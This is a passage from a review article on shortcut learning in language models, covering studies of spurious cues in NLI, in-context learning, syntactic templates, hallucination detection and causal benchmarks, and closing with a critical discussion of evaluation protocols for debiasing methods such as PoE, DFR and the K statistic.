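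| Position | 67.4 | 69.7 | 75.2 | 74.7 |
| Style | 70.0 | 72.0 | 69.3 | 70.3 |

GPT-4 performed well on examples that test for lexical overlap, the shortcut that caused BERT to misclassify most non-entailed pairs. Its accuracy fell most on the Negation set, from 85.6% to 54.3% zero-shot.

### Distraction or shortcut?

The Negation set relies on the logical principle that adding an always-true statement to a hypothesis doesn't change whether the premise entails it. But two of the six added phrases, "nothing comes from nothing" and "history never change", are not logical truths. A careful reader could answer "neutral" because the premise doesn't establish them. This affects only pairs that were originally entailed, about 11% of the set, so it can't explain a 31-point fall.

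Distraction is a more serious alternative explanation, because a strange remark about colours may confuse even a model that doesn't associate "not" with contradiction. The Position set is a rough control, since "red is red" is just as irrelevant but contains no negation. GPT-4 lost 18.2 points on that set, more than half of what it lost on the Negation set. The other seven models scored only 0.8 to 3.5 points lower on Negation than on Position, so negation itself explains little of their losses.

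GPT-4's results on the two sets differed by 13.1 points. Yuan and colleagues also found that GPT-4 answered "contradiction" more often on the Negation set, which is further evidence of a shortcut. Distraction can cause a different error. In one of their examples, a model answered "neutral" because it found no connection between "red is red" and the hypothesis.

The comparison is still imperfect because the Position phrases are repeated and appear in four different places. A cleaner test would add "green is not red" to one copy of each hypothesis and "green is green" to another, then count how many more contradictions the model predicts with the first phrase than with the second.

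### A preference for one answer

With the few-shot prompt, ChatGLM3-6B, a small open model, probably gave almost every pair the same answer, regardless of overlap. It labelled 100% of the entailed pairs and 0% of the non-entailed pairs correctly on all three HANS sets, as a model using the HANS shortcuts would. But it scored only 35.6% on the Standard set, where always answering "entailment" would give 33.3%.

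Llama 2 70B showed nearly the same pattern with the few-shot prompt, scoring at least 99.6% on entailed pairs and at most 3.6% on non-entailed ones. It scored 57.8% on the Standard set, so it can't have answered "entailment" every time. A shortcut is therefore a better explanation for Llama 2 70B than for ChatGLM3-6B.

A model can look robust to a shortcut simply because it prefers a label other than the one the shortcut predicts. Mistral-7B tended to answer "neutral" on the Standard set. In the zero-shot test of lexical overlap, it got 96.2% of the non-entailed pairs right, but only 53.9% of the entailed ones.

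Yuan and colleagues credit chain-of-thought prompts with reducing reliance on shortcuts, but the evidence has the same problem. They report that such a prompt raised Llama 2 13B's accuracy on non-entailed constituent pairs from 0.8% to 41.7% while lowering its accuracy on entailed pairs from 95.9% to 53.9%. Its average was therefore about 48% with either prompt. The model gave different answers but was no better at telling the two kinds of pair apart.

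GPT-4's improvement on the constituent pairs was real, because its accuracy on non-entailed pairs rose by 14 points while its accuracy on entailed ones barely changed. However, the zero-shot chain-of-thought prompt lowered its accuracy on non-entailed subsequence pairs from 73.5% to 61.3%.

Solved examples in the prompt can also shift a model towards one answer. Three MultiNLI examples lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy on non-entailed constituent pairs from 40.2% to 9.3% and raised it on entailed pairs from 67.5% to 96.7%. When Yuan and colleagues took the examples from the shortcut sets instead, GPT-3.5 did better than with no examples on all six sets, averaged over both labels. They concluded that the results were still worse than with no examples, but their figures support this only for the non-entailed subsequence and constituent pairs.

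### Scoring the explanations

Shortcut Suite also includes four measures of what a model writes besides its answer. A fidelity score compares BERT's representations of the prompt and the response. A consistency score uses an NLI model to check every pair of steps in the written reasoning, and the explanation fails if that model gives any pair more than a one-in-three probability of being a contradiction. A quality score averages fidelity and consistency. A confidence score records the tested model's stated confidence, which was rarely below 60% and often far above its accuracy.

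The consistency score is hard to trust on this task. With the zero-shot chain-of-thought prompt, GPT-4 labelled every non-entailed overlap pair correctly, but only 11.3% of its explanations passed the consistency check. To explain why "The actor was encouraged by the lawyer" doesn't entail "The actor encouraged the lawyer", a model has to mention both statements, and the NLI model may count that as a contradiction in the reasoning.

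### Correlations in the prompt's examples

A few-shot prompt resembles a tiny training set, and researchers can control every example in it. In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) used this control to create correlations of known strength. They chose a label c, such as "positive", and a trigger s, such as a word or a short sentence. They added s to the prompt examples labelled c, then to test texts with a different label. A model that has learned "s means c" will get these texts wrong.

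In the main experiment, the prompt contained four examples and the trigger came at the end of each text. GPT-2 large's accuracy on one set of film reviews fell from 63.5% to 22.0% when the trigger was a common word. The accuracy of OPT-13B, an open model from Meta, fell from 96.0% to 62.3% on SST-2 when the trigger was the sentence "This is a shortcut."

Tang and colleagues also ran the two controls needed to rule out the trigger simply distracting the models. Adding the trigger only to the prompt changed accuracy by less than 5 points in nearly all cases, and adding it only to the test texts changed accuracy by less than 4 points. Accuracy fell sharply only when the trigger was in both, so the models must have learned the association from the prompt. Shortcut Suite has no equally direct control for its Negation set.

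The researchers also claim that larger models rely more on such triggers, but the evidence is mixed. With a word as the trigger, the smaller of the two GPT-2 models lost much less than the larger one, but it scored only about 50% even without a trigger, so it was probably guessing. With the sentence trigger on product reviews, the two models lost 42.5 and 49.7 points. OPT-13B usually lost more than the smaller OPT models on classification, but with the sentence trigger on product reviews it lost 34.6 points, while the 1.3B model lost 49.8.

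In one test, OPT models had to find the name of a film's director in a text. The researchers put "##" around the director's name in the prompt's examples, but around an actor's name in the test text. The smallest and largest models lost similar amounts, 8.3 and 7.9 points. When the marker was a word instead, the smallest model lost 15.6 points and the largest lost 6.6.

Triggers in a fixed position had more effect than randomly placed ones, and the effect generally weakened as the number of examples rose from two to eight. Choosing examples that worked well on ordinary texts did not prevent the effect. With eight examples, a trigger in one of them caused a larger fall than a trigger in four. Tang and colleagues take this as a sign of how readily models detect shortcuts. This is odd if the models were learning from the correlation, since one example provides less evidence than four.

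This method measures how a model responds to a new correlation, but not which correlations it learned during training. Tang and colleagues also left out NLI, because models learned it poorly from examples in a prompt. Later work proposes remedies. *In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2024) trains models to learn from prompts on tasks with spurious features. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) edits the cue in several ways and combines the model's answers to the edited versions. This needs no training data, but the user has to know the cue in advance.

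Solved examples in a prompt can cause scoring errors. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) describes Gemma and Llama models that often answered every example in the prompt before the test question. A program that read only the first line therefore scored the answer to the wrong question. On one cue, the original Llama model scored 0.065 if these lists of answers counted as no answer, and 0.539 if the researchers dropped the lists that never reached the test question.

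### Sentence structures tied to subjects

A few developers do publish their training data, including those of the OLMo 2 models. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, used these models to study correlations between a sentence's structure and its subject, or domain. They describe structure by a syntactic template, which is a sequence of parts of speech. A template t is spuriously predictive in a domain d if it is much more common there than in the data as a whole:

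p(t | d) ≫ p(t)

If most training questions built like "Where is Paris located?" are about geography, a model may give a geographical answer to any sentence with the same grammatical structure. In one example, a model answered "France" to the meaningless "Quickly sit Paris clouded?"

To test this under controlled conditions, Shaib and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 2 models of three sizes on 21,606 statements of facts from Wikipedia. The facts covered 17 relations, such as a place's country or a book's genre, and each relation had its own template. The wording was deliberately neutral, as in "Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with France." The models then had to supply the last word of statements written either in their usual template or in one from another domain.

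The test sentences also came in four altered versions. Three kept the template but replaced words with synonyms, antonyms or random words of the same part of speech. The fourth was a paraphrase with a different structure. The table gives accuracy in per cent, first with the usual template and then with a template from another domain.

| Wording | 1B model | 7B model | 13B model |
|---|---|---|---|
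| Exact | 93 / 42 | 92 / 51 | 94 / 40 |
| Synonyms | 91 / 40 | 91 / 43 | 93 / 42 |
| Antonyms | 90 / 41 | 90 / 49 | 93 / 56 |
| Random words | 24 / 25 | 22 / 27 | 13 / 24 |
| Paraphrase | 53 / 44 | 75 / 63 | 84 / 50 |

With the exact wording, changing the domain's template lowered the models' scores by 41 to 54 points, and the largest model did no better than the smallest. Substituting antonyms in the usual template made almost no difference, so the models' answers depended little on what the sentence said about the two names. But the models did badly with random words, even though these preserved the sequence of parts of speech, so their shortcut depended on some of the wording as well as the structure.

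The neutral wording makes the result harder to interpret because it doesn't specify whether to supply a person's birthplace, occupation or religion. The template may then be the only sign of which answer the researchers want, so relying on it is reasonable. The experiment shows that models can learn to associate templates with domains, but it may exaggerate how much this association harms models that receive clear questions.

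### Applying the test to existing models

Shaib and colleagues turned the experiment into a benchmark for models that others have trained. The procedure has three steps:

1. Extract templates from data used to train the model, or find frequent sequences of parts of speech with a program.
2. Combine every input with every template, and write the four altered versions of each template.
3. For each input, treat the templates with which the model answers correctly as in-domain and the others as cross-domain. Then compare its accuracy on the altered versions of the two groups.

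They applied this to Sentiment140, a set of tweets labelled by sentiment, and e-SNLI, a version of SNLI with explanations. Both are in an instruction dataset used to train OLMo 2. With synonyms, OLMo 2 7B's accuracy was 85% in-domain and 48% cross-domain on the tweets, and 61% and 46% on e-SNLI. GPT-4o fell from 69% to 36% on the tweets and from 44% to 21% on e-SNLI. Llama 4 Maverick scored 33% on the tweets both in-domain and cross-domain, and fell only from 84% to 81% on e-SNLI.

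Part of these gaps comes from how the third step sorts the templates. If a template is confusing, the model will probably fail with both it and its synonyms. The procedure classifies that template as cross-domain, so the gap appears even if syntax didn't contribute to the failure. A fairer comparison would sort the templates by how often they occur with each task in the training data, which is possible for OLMo 2.

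OLMo 2's results on the tweets also don't match the pattern that Shaib and colleagues require as evidence that a model relies on syntax. Such a model should do well in-domain even with antonyms and random words, but OLMo 2 scored 46% with antonyms and 15% with random words. They call the GPT-4o and Llama 4 results speculative, because nobody outside OpenAI and Meta can confirm that those models trained on the same data. They did not test reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

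### Invented people and hallucination detectors

In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem of unknown training data by training small models from scratch. They tested whether spurious correlations make hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as facts) harder to detect. They invented 20,000 people with six attributes each, including a birth city, university and employer, and trained the models on texts that described 10,000 of these people in 50 different wordings.

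The researchers linked surnames to attributes with a strength ρ between 0 and 1. With probability ρ, a person's attribute is the one assigned to their surname. Otherwise, it is a random choice from all m possible values, so the probability that the two match is

p(match) = ρ + (1 − ρ)/m

With 100 possible birth cities, the surname gives the right city 90.1% of the time when ρ is 0.9 and 1% of the time when ρ is 0. Unlike λ in the benchmark with "honestly", ρ directly controls how reliable the cue is.

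Wang and colleagues tested detectors that use a model's uncertainty, its attention to different words or its internal representations. Some worked well when ρ was 0, but most failed when it was 0.9. Results were similar when they further trained SmolLM2-1.7B, an existing open model. Training models to answer "I don't know" about unfamiliar people also worked less well as ρ rose. Larger models, up to 1 billion parameters, were no better.

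It makes sense that the confidence-based detectors fail. If a surname nearly always indicates the right city, a model's high confidence is statistically justified even for a person absent from its training data. High confidence then doesn't distinguish a memorised fact from a guess based on the surname, and the guess will be wrong for anyone who doesn't fit the pattern.

For existing models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3, the researchers couldn't set ρ. They instead measured how often the names in a question and in the model's answer occur in the same Wikipedia articles:

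J = (articles with both) / (articles with either)

If one name occurs in 40 articles, the other in 60 and both in 20, then 80 articles contain at least one of the names, and J is 20/80, or 0.25. The models answered factual questions from the SimpleQA dataset. As J rose, their stated confidence increased and their answers became more consistent across repeated attempts, even when the answers were wrong. For two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B, most detectors did barely better than chance on the questions with the highest J.

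J is only a rough substitute for ρ. Two names may occur together because of a real connection, and a high J doesn't prove that the association caused a wrong answer. The experiment with invented people is therefore much stronger evidence of causation than the tests on GPT-5 and the other existing models.

### Reasoning models

Reasoning could protect a model from shortcuts, but it could also produce a plausible justification for an answer reached through one. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) defines shortcut reasoning as getting the answer right when the prompt contains a hint and wrong when the hint is removed. This test requires no access to the training data, but it does need repeated attempts, because a model that is right half the time regardless of the hint would meet the definition in a quarter of single comparisons.

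*How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) examines how the behaviour develops in small models trained on arithmetic problems. In some problems, a particular number (0, 2 or 19) revealed information about the solution. Throughout training, the models skipped intermediate steps more often on these problems than on the full test set.

Superficial signs of reasoning can also mislead models. *Towards Evaluting Fake Reasoning Bias in Language Models* (2025) inserted phrases such as "wait, let me think" into questions with two options. Accuracy fell by 10% to 15% in the worst cases on human preference datasets, and ordinary language models were more robust on average than reasoning models. However, the incorrect option was always second, so a cue that made models favour the second option would have the same effect.

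### Shortcuts in generated causal questions

In October 2026, Clarke, Karn and colleagues tested more recent OpenAI models in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*. They examined CLADDER, a 2023 program that generates yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. A model can't have memorised all the questions because the program can always generate new ones, but the program's questions repeat the same patterns.

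Many questions ask whether an action would increase or decrease the chance of an outcome. The text first gives the probability of the outcome without the action and then the probability with it. A model can nearly always answer correctly by comparing the two numbers and checking which word the question uses, while ignoring the causal relationships in the rest of the text. In questions about collider bias, the answer depends only on whether the question asks if one thing affects another or if it does not.

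Clarke and colleagues generated 9,866 questions and trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on features such as a question's length, certain phrases and the order of its probabilities. They then applied the classifier to CounterBench, an independently created set of causal questions. The table compares the classifier's results with four from OpenAI models, in per cent. Guessing gives 50%.

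| Model | All CLADDER questions | Collider bias only | CounterBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 86.8 | 100.0 | 79.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.4 | 56.9 | 51.9 |
| GPT-5.5 with reasoning | 94.7 | 94.5 | 50.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.4 | 73.1 | 49.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning | 93.5 | 69.7 | 52.1 |

The random forest matters most here because it can't reason about causes but still did better than both non-reasoning OpenAI models. Pacchiardi and colleagues had found few signs of shortcuts in CLADDER, probably because their word counts don't capture a comparison between two numbers.

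Clarke and colleagues then deleted information that a correct solution should require. Removing the background conditions and the description of what causes what lowered the accuracy of five recent models by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. When they removed some or all of the probabilities, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. In another test, they deleted one word fragment at a time from questions for GPT-5.2. Deleting "hard" from "hard-working" in one question reduced the model's accuracy from 100% to about 0% over 100 attempts.

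They think the models most likely learned CLADDER's patterns from copies of its questions in their training data. This is possible, since four open models that started near chance all exceeded 80% after fine-tuning on 2,000 examples.

The collider-bias results are hard to reconcile with that explanation. This question type has the simplest pattern, and the random forest learned it perfectly, but GPT-5.6 Sol got only 69.7% right even with reasoning. A model that has never seen CLADDER may also compare the two probabilities, because that is a sensible guess when it doesn't analyse the whole problem. The deletion tests are good evidence that the benchmark doesn't require full causal reasoning, but they don't show where the models' methods came from.

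The CounterBench results are also ambiguous. Clarke and colleagues interpret the models' near-chance scores as a failure to generalise. But the random forest's 79.1% suggests that CounterBench has surface patterns of its own, so it isn't a test of reasoning alone either. The prompt asked the commercial models for a one-word answer, and such uniform scores could also come from the prompt or from unclear questions. Having people answer a sample of the questions would help distinguish these explanations.

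## The case for a common evaluation protocol

In most papers on debiasing, the researchers who propose a method also choose the test sets, the rival methods and the rule for picking the final model. A common evaluation protocol would fix these choices in advance. There is strong evidence that published results are not comparable as they stand, and shared rules could largely correct that. The evidence that text benchmarks disagree about the best method is weaker, and some of that disagreement would remain under any rules.

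### Four methods, four set-ups

Four papers published between 2023 and 2026 show how much the choices vary. *CausalAPM* (Gao, Dou and colleagues, 2023) divides BERT's representation of a text into a large part for meaning and a small part for surface information such as word overlap, then limits the small part's influence on the prediction.

Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, propose a method called InterpoLL. A small auxiliary model first sorts the training examples into those it classifies correctly, which probably fit the shortcut, and those it gets wrong. Whenever BERT trains on an example xᵢ that fits, InterpoLL mixes in an example xⱼ that doesn't fit but has the same label:

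zᵢ = (1 − a) f(xᵢ) + a f(xⱼ)

Here f(x) is BERT's representation of a text and a is a random number between 0 and 0.5.

*Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents CHORD, which uses several other pretrained models to look for examples that contradict a shortcut. It then retrains BERT's final layer, sampling those examples more often. In the fourth paper, on UNMASK, Ravuru and Srivastava supplied the patterns they had discovered to several existing debiasing methods.

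| Paper | Tests of shortcuts in text | Base models | Training runs | Choice of final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CausalAPM | HANS, FEVER-Symmetric, PAWS | BERT-base | Not given with the set-up | Two best checkpoints, without naming the data used to choose them |
| InterpoLL | HANS, FEVER-Symmetric, PAWS, CivilComments-WILDS and others | BERT-base, plus eight larger models in one experiment | 5 | Not stated |
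| CHORD | MultiNLI negation groups, CivilComments-WILDS | BERT-base | 10 for the final layer, all on one trained BERT | Last checkpoint |
| UNMASK | HANS, MultiNLI negation groups, CivilComments-WILDS | BERT-base, RoBERTa-base | 3 | Not given in the main text |

No test appears in all four papers. CausalAPM and CHORD share no tests, so their published scores can't show which works better.

Using the same test doesn't solve the problem either, because papers still report different baseline scores and different gains for the same method. The next table compares ordinary training (ERM) with two older debiasing methods, all using BERT-base. Product of experts (PoE) trains the main model together with a simple model that captures the suspected bias. Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) retrains only the final layer, on groups of equal size. The table shows overall accuracy for HANS and worst-group accuracy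 for CivilComments, both in per cent.

| Test and paper | ERM | PoE | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANS, CausalAPM paper | 61.1 | 66.3 | Not tested |
| HANS, InterpoLL paper | 62.4 | 69.7 | 72.3 |
| HANS, UNMASK paper | 52.4 | 63.8 | No better than ERM |
| CivilComments, InterpoLL paper | 63.5 | 69.6 | 69.8 |
| CivilComments, UNMASK paper | 59.0 | 66.0 | 71.8 |
| CivilComments, CHORD paper | 57.1 | Not tested | 70.1 |

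On HANS, PoE's advantage over ERM is 5.2, 7.3 or 11.4 points, depending on the paper. DFR gains 9.9 points in one paper and nothing in another. Subtracting each paper's own baseline therefore doesn't make the results comparable, partly because PoE and DFR are each families of methods. Each team has to decide which cues to give the simple model in PoE or how to define the groups in DFR, and those decisions can affect the results more than which of the two methods is used.

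The CivilComments results also suggest that the set-ups differ in ways the papers don't describe. Average accuracy after ordinary training is 85.2% in Korakakis and colleagues' paper but above 92% in the other two.

The CHORD paper contains an even larger discrepancy. Four methods that use no group labels, including CHORD, have worst-group accuracies between 79.5% and 80.5% on CivilComments. Two methods that do use group labels, DFR and the worst-group training method GroupDRO, score about 70%. A ten-point advantage from having less information about the shortcut would be surprising, and the paper doesn't explain the gap. For each rival method, Li, Liu and colleagues took the better of the published score and their own reproduction. This favours the rival methods, but one column can then combine results from several set-ups.

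### Tuning on the challenge set

A challenge set should measure how a model performs on data that its developers did not optimise for. It no longer does this if they use it to make development decisions. Suppose a team trains ten versions of a model, tests all ten on HANS and reports the best. That version may be better than the others or just lucky, and its HANS score is not enough to tell which.

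Choosing the best-scoring of several versions can inflate results considerably when scores vary between runs. If scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of 4.4 points, the best of three equally good versions will score about 3.7 points above their true average, and the best of ten about 6.8 points above it. Many published improvements are no larger than this.

Papers often leave it unclear whether researchers tuned their models on the challenge sets. Gao and colleagues trained for six passes over the data and evaluated "checkpoints with top-2 performance" on the challenge sets. The procedure is sound if they ranked the checkpoints on ordinary MultiNLI data, but the reported scores are too high if they ranked them on HANS.

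Korakakis and colleagues used HANS to compare four ways of drawing the random number a. Drawing it evenly between 0 and 0.5, as in their main experiments, gave much better results than the alternatives. They also compared auxiliary models, and the one used in their main experiments had the highest HANS score (75.6%, against 74.8% to 75.3% for the others). They may have made these comparisons as checks after the main experiments, but they don't say which came first. The choice of range for a could explain some of InterpoLL's lead, but the choice of auxiliary model can't, since even the lowest of these scores is above the best rival method's 72.5%.

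Unequal tuning is a related problem. *Are We Learning Yet?* (Liao, Taori and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 107 surveys of evaluation in machine learning and found that researchers often tune their own method more carefully than the methods they compare it with. The CHORD paper gives an example from outside NLP, a test of emotion recognition from speech. GroupDRO's average worst-group accuracy was 53.3%, slightly below the 54.0% for ordinary training and well below CHORD's 59.9%. Li, Liu and colleagues had not tuned GroupDRO, and they acknowledge that tuning might improve its score.

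### Variation between training runs

Two runs of the same training program can produce different models if their random seeds differ, because the seed determines the order of the examples and the starting values of any new layers. The difference is usually small on ordinary test data but can be much larger on a challenge set, since models that agree on typical examples may handle unusual ones differently.

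In Ravuru and Srivastava's experiments, the standard deviation of PoE's accuracy was 0.3 points on MultiNLI and 4.1 points on HANS. For SCER, another debiasing method, it was 0.15 and 2.9 points. Korakakis and colleagues found less variation on HANS, between 0.5 and 1.8 points, so the variation also depends on the set-up.

The best HANS result for BERT in the UNMASK paper was 65.0%, from a version of PoE that gives rare groups more weight. Plain PoE scored 63.8%. With three runs each and standard deviations of 4.4 and 4.1 points, the standard error of the difference is

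√[(4.4² + 4.1²) / 3] ≈ 3.5 points

The observed difference of 1.2 points is too small to show which version is better, though both clearly improved on ordinary training. Each method would need about 17 runs for a three-point difference to be twice its standard error.

The variation between runs also depends on which parts of training are repeated. CHORD's ten runs on MultiNLI had a standard deviation of only 0.11 points in worst-group accuracy, but, as Li, Liu and colleagues state, they all started from the same trained BERT and repeated only the training of the final layer. They repeated the full procedure with separately trained models only on CelebA, a collection of face photographs, where the variation was still small (0.47 points). Whether it would also be small with separately trained BERT models remains untested.

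### Benchmarks that favour different methods

Even comparable results would not settle which method to use if the best method depends on the benchmark. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) examined this in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, using results from SubpopBench, a 2023 comparison of 22 methods by Yang and colleagues. For each pair of benchmarks, they calculated the correlation between the methods' worst-group accuracies. A correlation near 1 means that methods that do well on one benchmark also do well on the other, while a negative correlation means they tend to do badly on the other.

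Results on two image benchmarks, Waterbirds and NICO++, were negatively correlated. Waterbirds tests whether a model recognises birds by their background, and NICO++ covers common objects in settings such as grass, rock or water. DFR was the best method on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++. The methods' scores varied by similar amounts on both (standard deviations of 6.2 and 5.8 points), so one benchmark having become too easy does not explain the disagreement. Bell and colleagues found similar disagreement in published results from WILDS.

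Bell and colleagues propose three requirements for a benchmark that compares debiasing methods, including "ERM failure" and "discriminative power". ERM failure means that ordinary training produces a model that does much worse on some groups than on others. Otherwise, there is no problem for a method to solve. Discriminative power means that different methods get different worst-group accuracies. Bell and colleagues measure ERM failure with the standard deviation across groups and discriminative power with the standard deviation across methods.

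The third requirement is convergent validity. A benchmark should agree with others that pose a similar problem and disagree with those that pose a different one. Testing this requires a measure of similarity, and Bell and colleagues introduce a statistic called K for this purpose.

### How K works

K measures how much of a task's difficulty comes from the spurious correlation. Mutual information between the spurious feature and the label is not enough for this, because it ignores how easily a model can detect the feature. If someone replaced every background in Waterbirds with random noise, the original land and water labels would still correlate with the bird labels, but no model could use that correlation.

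To calculate K, a researcher trains two copies of the same base model. One copy uses ordinary training. The other uses weights that make up for differences in group size:

wᵢ = N / N_g

Here N is the number of training examples and N_g is the number in example i's group. In a training set of 10,000, an example from a group of 5,000 has a weight of 2, and one from a group of 100 has a weight of 100. The second copy therefore pays a high price for using a shortcut that fails on the small group. K compares the probabilities that the two models give to the correct labels Y of the worst test group, given its inputs X:

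K = log [P(Y | X, M_RW) / P(Y | X, M_ERM)]

M_RW is the reweighted model and M_ERM is the ordinary one. The published values are presumably averages per example, because they are so small. If so, and if the logarithm is natural, a K of 1 means the reweighted model typically gives the correct label about 2.7 times as much probability, for instance 0.60 instead of 0.22. A K near zero means reweighting makes little difference, so the spurious correlation probably isn't what makes the task hard.

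Bell and colleagues checked K on altered versions of the image benchmarks, where it rose when they strengthened the correlation and fell when they added noise to the backgrounds. They also built Citybirds, a copy of Waterbirds with urban and rural scenes instead of land and water, and both had a K of 1.32. Replacing the reweighted model with one trained by GroupDRO gave almost the same values. K depends on accurate group labels, and it became less informative as the researchers introduced more labelling errors.

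To measure each benchmark's convergent validity, they plotted its correlation with every other benchmark against the difference in K and fitted a straight line. If the correlation falls by 0.41 for each unit of difference in K, the convergent validity is 0.41. The table gives results for the two text benchmarks and, for comparison, two image benchmarks. ImageNetBG tests whether models rely on backgrounds in photographs of nine classes of object.

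| Benchmark | K | Spread across groups (points) | Spread across methods (points) | Convergent validity | Best method | Its worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.81 | 10.89 | −0.04 | GroupDRO | 75.58% |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 19.40 | 8.06 | 0.30 | GroupDRO | 72.53% |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 | LISA | 86.98% |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 | CRT | 78.22% |

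ImageNetBG fails all three requirements. Bell and colleagues conclude that MultiNLI meets the requirements for ERM failure and discriminative power but lacks convergent validity. They don't regard this as a criticism of MultiNLI, which was not designed as a test of spurious correlations.

### A weak point in the verdict on MultiNLI

The conclusion about MultiNLI is less secure than the table suggests. Bell and colleagues compare 11 benchmarks, of which only MultiNLI and CivilComments are text benchmarks. They calculated K with BERT for these two and with ResNet-50, an image model, for the other nine. In a footnote, they say that K values from different base models can't be compared.

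MultiNLI's convergent validity is estimated from the differences in K between it and other benchmarks, nearly all of which consist of images. If those differences have no clear meaning, neither does the slope of the line fitted to them. The only legitimate comparison is with CivilComments, and a single point can't determine a slope. The same objection applies to the favourable result for CivilComments. The study gives good evidence that image benchmarks disagree with each other, but it doesn't establish whether either text benchmark has convergent validity.

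MultiNLI's K is a separate reason for caution, since the two BERT models can legitimately be compared with each other. K is negative, which means that reweighting slightly lowered the probability assigned to the worst group's correct labels. This seems to conflict with Sagawa and colleagues' finding that GroupDRO with early stopping raised worst-group accuracy by more than 11 points. The two findings may be compatible, because K measures probabilities rather than accuracy and the studies trained their models differently.

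### HANS against CivilComments

The UNMASK experiments avoid the problem with K because they compare methods on two text benchmarks with the same base model. Ravuru and Srivastava report that the ranking of the methods reverses between the two benchmarks. LEACE, in the table below, erases the directions in the representation that correspond to the discovered patterns. All figures are percentages for BERT.

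| Method | HANS accuracy | CivilComments worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PoE with group weights | 65.0 | 64.7 |
| PoE | 63.8 | 66.0 |
| SCER | 59.6 | 67.1 |
| LEACE | 57.3 | 65.4 |
| DFR | No better than ERM | 71.8 |
| ERM | 52.4 | 59.0 |

The weighted version of PoE was best on HANS but had the lowest CivilComments score of the debiasing methods. DFR was best on CivilComments but did not help on HANS. On CivilComments it beat SCER, the next-best method, by 4.8 points, which is more than the variation between runs (standard deviations of 1.9 and 0.5 points), and it also came first with RoBERTa. Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that DFR fails on HANS because the relevant patterns are spread across the syntax of two sentences and three labels, and retraining the final layer can't change how the rest of the model represents them.

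In Korakakis and colleagues' experiments, DFR did better than PoE on HANS (72.3% against 69.7%) and about equally well on CivilComments (69.8% against 69.6%), so their results don't show this reversal. DFR's supposed inability to handle HANS may therefore be specific to one implementation, trained on groups from one set of patterns. An apparent disagreement between two benchmarks can come from how a team set up one method.

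Korakakis and colleagues also tested nine existing debiasing methods on both benchmarks, which allows a rough version of Bell and colleagues' analysis for text alone. The correlation between the nine pairs of scores is about 0.3, which is weak agreement at best. However, the nine scores on each benchmark lie within about three points of each other, so chance could have changed their order considerably. Every method did better than ordinary training on both benchmarks, and InterpoLL scored highest on both. On this evidence, debiasing helps whichever text benchmark is used, and the choice of benchmark mainly affects how methods with similar scores are ranked.

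Some of the disagreement may also come from how the scores are calculated, since the HANS score is an average over both labels and the CivilComments score covers only the worst-performing group.

### What shared rules have achieved so far

Results from metric learning, which trains models to place similar items close together, suggest that common evaluation rules can change conclusions. Liao and colleagues describe several comparisons in which researchers gave all methods the same network and tuning budget. The differences between the best methods were then marginal, because most of the apparent progress had come from better networks and more tuning.

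BLEU, the usual score in machine translation, can vary by up to 1.8 points depending on how a program splits and normalises the text, while the top two systems on one dataset differed by 0.14 points. SacreBLEU, a standard program, now lets everyone calculate the score the same way.

SubpopBench applies this idea to spurious correlations and related problems. According to Bell and colleagues, it tries 16 random combinations of training settings for each method and selects the one with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data. It then trains the method with those settings on three random seeds and reports worst-group accuracy on the test data. All its text benchmarks use BERT-base. These rules address most of the inconsistencies among the four debiasing papers.

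However, choosing settings by worst-group accuracy requires group labels for the validation data. SubpopBench uses these labels to tune every method, including ordinary training and methods designed for cases where nobody knows the shortcut. The comparison therefore shows how well each method performs when someone has already identified the shortcut, and it may mislead readers about how the methods would perform otherwise.

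A common protocol can remove differences between papers, but it can't make two benchmarks favour the same method. Bell and colleagues found their disagreements within SubpopBench, where all methods had followed the same rules.

### If the disagreement is real

One objection to a common protocol is that such disagreement may reflect real differences between the problems. There is no reason to expect one method to be best for both word overlap in NLI and identity terms in toxic comments. A protocol that averaged the two scores might rank first a method that suits neither.

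Bell and colleagues accept the premise but not the conclusion. They advise a user with a new dataset to calculate its K, find the valid benchmark with the closest K and choose the method that performed best on it. They tested this advice on eight image datasets, treating each in turn as new. The table compares the resulting worst-group accuracies with those from two simpler rules, which choose the method with the best average over all benchmarks (GroupDRO) or over the valid ones (ReSample, which balances the groups by sampling). The last row is calculated from the others.

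| Dataset | Best average, all benchmarks | Best average, valid benchmarks | Best on closest benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (hair colour) | 87.22 | 85.37 | 87.41 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 71.82 | 74.21 | 73.95 |
| Citybirds | 89.46 | 88.16 | 88.52 |
| CMNIST (coloured digits) | 70.83 | 70.99 | 71.09 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 75.90 | 80.00 | 72.31 |
| NICO++ | 33.33 | 35.56 | 35.56 |
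| Waterbirds | 84.79 | 85.57 | 86.68 |
| Dollar Street (household objects) | 58.65 | 58.81 | 59.25 |
| Mean | 71.5 | 72.3 | 71.8 |

The closest-benchmark rule gave the best result, or tied for it, on five of the eight datasets. But it had a lower mean than using ReSample everywhere because it lost 7.7 points on MetaShift. Without that dataset, it would have the highest mean, by about half a point. The differences on most other datasets are also small, so the test doesn't show a dependable advantage for either rule.

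Some of the comparisons are also unusually favourable. Bell and colleagues built Citybirds as a copy of Waterbirds, and each is the other's closest benchmark. A user with a new dataset will rarely have such a close match.

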